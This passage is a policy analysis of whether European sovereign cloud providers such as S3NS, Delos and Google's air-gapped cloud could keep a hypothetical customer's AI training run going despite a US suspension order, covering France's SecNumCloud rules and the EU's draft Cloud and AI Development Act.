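Bleu and Delos are better prepared because they already run Microsoft software. Bleu, which is owned by the telecom company Orange and the consultancy Capgemini, serves the French market. Delos serves the German public sector. According to *Delos Cloud*, on the directory site european.cloud, Germany's cybersecurity agency controls the data that flow out of Delos's cloud, and Delos would keep working without software updates in a crisis, though the site gives no time limit. The two companies have agreed to help each other in emergencies, but both depend on Microsoft and would lose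 its support at the same time.

European-owned cloud providers are still exposed to some American pressure. S3NS offers Nvidia H100 chips, and BIS could use export controls to block replacements. Thales, SAP and Capgemini also do a lot of business in the United States. Telekom Deutschland cancelled Bank Melli's contracts in 2018 without an American order, and a European cloud company might do the same.

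### A disconnected installation

Google Cloud Air-Gapped has no connection to Google or the public internet, so Google cannot send it a stop command. Gupta and Haridas describe it as built to remain disconnected "in perpetuity". Its users include the German armed forces, the UK Ministry of Defence and a NATO agency.

The effect of a US order depends largely on who operates the system. A customer can have Google's staff run it or hire another company. If Google runs it, a US order could require Google to withdraw those employees or have them shut the machines down on site. If a European company runs it, the United States can cut off updates, support and spare parts, but the machines would keep running. They would slowly become less secure, and some chips would fail from ordinary faults.

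All these estimates of how long the clouds could keep running come from companies with a product to sell, and no one seems to have publicly tested one of these clouds by cutting it off from its American supplier for months. Still, even the shortest estimate is long compared with a training run. A 60-day run could start the day after Google withdrew from S3NS and finish about ten months before the 12-month limit.

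### Whether a large training run would fit

None of these services seems to advertise a cluster anywhere near 16,000 connected chips. Futurum Group's *S3NS & Sovereignty* lists H100s among the products of S3NS, a French company, but gives no quantity. S3NS has a single region, and a second Thales-run region in Germany was still in preview in 2026. The Delos project has focused on office software for civil servants, according to the German government's answers in the Bundestag's *Microsoft und die Bundesverwaltung* (2024).

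A smaller cluster would take too long. If S3NS could spare 1,000 H100s for Customer C, work that takes 60 days on 16,000 chips would take 960 days, even at the same efficiency. C would have done little more than a third of the work by the time S3NS reached Google's estimate of how long it could keep running alone.

The EU wants to build larger sites, and on 30 July 2026 it invited bids for "AI gigafactories", a programme intended to mobilise €20 billion, as Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026) reports. Bidding was still open in November. The Commission originally planned these sites for training the most advanced models. If a European company eventually ran one, C might have somewhere to train that US officials could not shut down through an American cloud provider. C would still need foreign chips, because the EU depends almost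 entirely on the United States and Asia for advanced ones.

### France's certificate and the EU's draft law

Governments can encourage sovereign clouds by requiring public bodies to buy them. France certifies cloud services under its SecNumCloud scheme. To qualify, a provider must limit any single non-EU shareholder to 24% of its capital or votes, and all non-EU shareholders together to 39%, according to Forrester's *S3NS Summit Highlights Sovereignty And Trusted Cloud Progress*. The provider S3NS qualified in December 2025. Amazon's European cloud could not qualify, even with complete technical separation from the United States, because Amazon wholly owns it.

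French supporters of the ownership limit argue that a parent company can give orders that no technical barrier will stop. American officials and companies object that the limit excludes American companies from public contracts because of their nationality, regardless of the security they offer. The limit addresses the problem in the Irish case, where the US government's power comes mainly from the American parent. But it is a poor measure of dependence on American software, since S3NS met it while running Google's software.

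The European Commission proposed a wider scheme, the Cloud and AI Development Act, on 3 June 2026. It would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels. Digital Magazin's *Cloud* (2026) summarises the requirements and the share of government data that the Commission expects at each level:

- **Level 1** requires data centres in Europe and would hold 70% of the data.
- **Level 2** also requires that no state outside the EU can shut the service down remotely, and would hold 20%.
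- **Level 3** requires European headquarters, control and staff, and would hold 9%.
- **Level 4** adds requirements for hardware, and would hold the small remainder.

Only the top three levels deal with suspension orders. An American provider's ordinary cloud region in Europe could probably meet the main requirement of level 1, so most government data could stay where a US order to the parent company would still work. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) argues that the law would probably preserve the status quo.

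The American technology industry thinks the act would go too far. ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* reports that the think tank ECIPE estimated the act would cost €115 billion over ten years, more than six times the Commission's upper figure of €18 billion. ECIPE produced the estimate with money from CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members include Amazon and Google. Much of the difference comes from assuming that private companies would have to rewrite their software. The proposal does not impose that cost, but it is possible because the act would let the Commission extend the strict rules to sectors such as banking and energy.

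Two members of the European Parliament, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented a draft report on the act on 11 November 2026, and parliamentary committees were due to discuss it on 1 December. The two members want common standards and accredited auditors, because they fear that providers could otherwise choose the country whose label is easiest to get. Van Lanschot warned that Europe's critical systems run on foreign technology and that "someone else can switch it off", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). Parliament has yet to adopt a final position and agree a text with the member states' governments. Even if the act passed unchanged, it would mainly govern what public bodies buy, so it would not protect Customer C.

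### The "magic button" cable and Malaysia

The June 2026 order against Anthropic strengthened the European argument. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, called it proof that the United States held "a real 'kill-switch'". Reuters' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of American tech* (2026) describes a cable that the State Department sent to diplomats worldwide on 16 July with replies to such claims. The department denied that pausing "narrow uses" of a technology, or asking for 30 days of testing before a release, amounted to a kill switch, and wrote that there was "no government 'magic button'".

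As far as anyone outside the government knows, the statement is literally true of cloud computing, because officials cannot directly control machines in Dublin and have to act through a company. But the hyperscaler can control them, so the government does not need direct control if the company obeys, as Anthropic did in June.

The cable also told diplomats to promote American AI as the best available and to describe attempts to build rivals from scratch as wasteful. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations sympathised with the safety reasons for the June order, but thought Trump's use of tariffs and sanctions against allies made that pitch hard to sell. ITPro's *US cloud 'kill switch' is as dangerous as ransomware, European businesses fear* reports that, in a survey of 1,500 firms in Britain, France and Germany, 74% were at least somewhat concerned about a kill switch. Proton, a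 Swiss company that sells alternatives to American services, ran the survey.

The discussion in Malaysia that Rubio mentioned in his November cable was about American access to data under the CLOUD Act, not shutdowns. Malaysia has reason to care about both, because Chinese companies rent AI chips there and the November BIS rule requires licences for new chips. In reply, the American side can point to investment such as Google's new cloud region in Malaysia. Google presents its spending there as support for the government's economic programme.

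### How much time each obstacle would add

A lawsuit by the provider would delay the shutdown only if a judge acted before the machines stopped. Even TikTok's quick injunction took days, whereas a provider could halt Customer C's chips within hours. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the same day, but would hesitate if officials described an emergency and offered classified evidence. Microsoft's promise to sue is therefore more likely to shorten an interruption than to prevent one.

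A European court order would have the same timing problem in an ordinary region. By the time an Irish judge ruled, C would probably be asking to restart the run, which might need help from Seattle. In a sovereign cloud, the people under the order could carry it out. A German judge could tell the directors of AWS's European company not to obey Amazon, and their staff could keep the machines running.

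Local operators would delay a suspension the most. The directors of AWS's European cloud might take a day or two to get legal advice even if they then obeyed, and C could copy its checkpoint elsewhere in the meantime. An order to Google alone would probably not stop a 60-day run at S3NS. The United States would have to threaten Thales or restrict chip supplies, and either would take weeks to have much effect.

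The other two customers would gain less by moving to S3NS. Customer B is American, so US officials could send an order to B itself. S3NS would need a BIS licence to rent Customer A that many chips, and it might be reluctant to take the risk because A is Chinese-owned.

C would also remain under the authority of the country where it trained. French officials could order S3NS to halt the run, and its technicians could probably do so as quickly as any other provider's. If France believed the American warning about AI research, the sovereign cloud would delay the halt only until the two governments agreed. Otherwise, C could probably finish its run.
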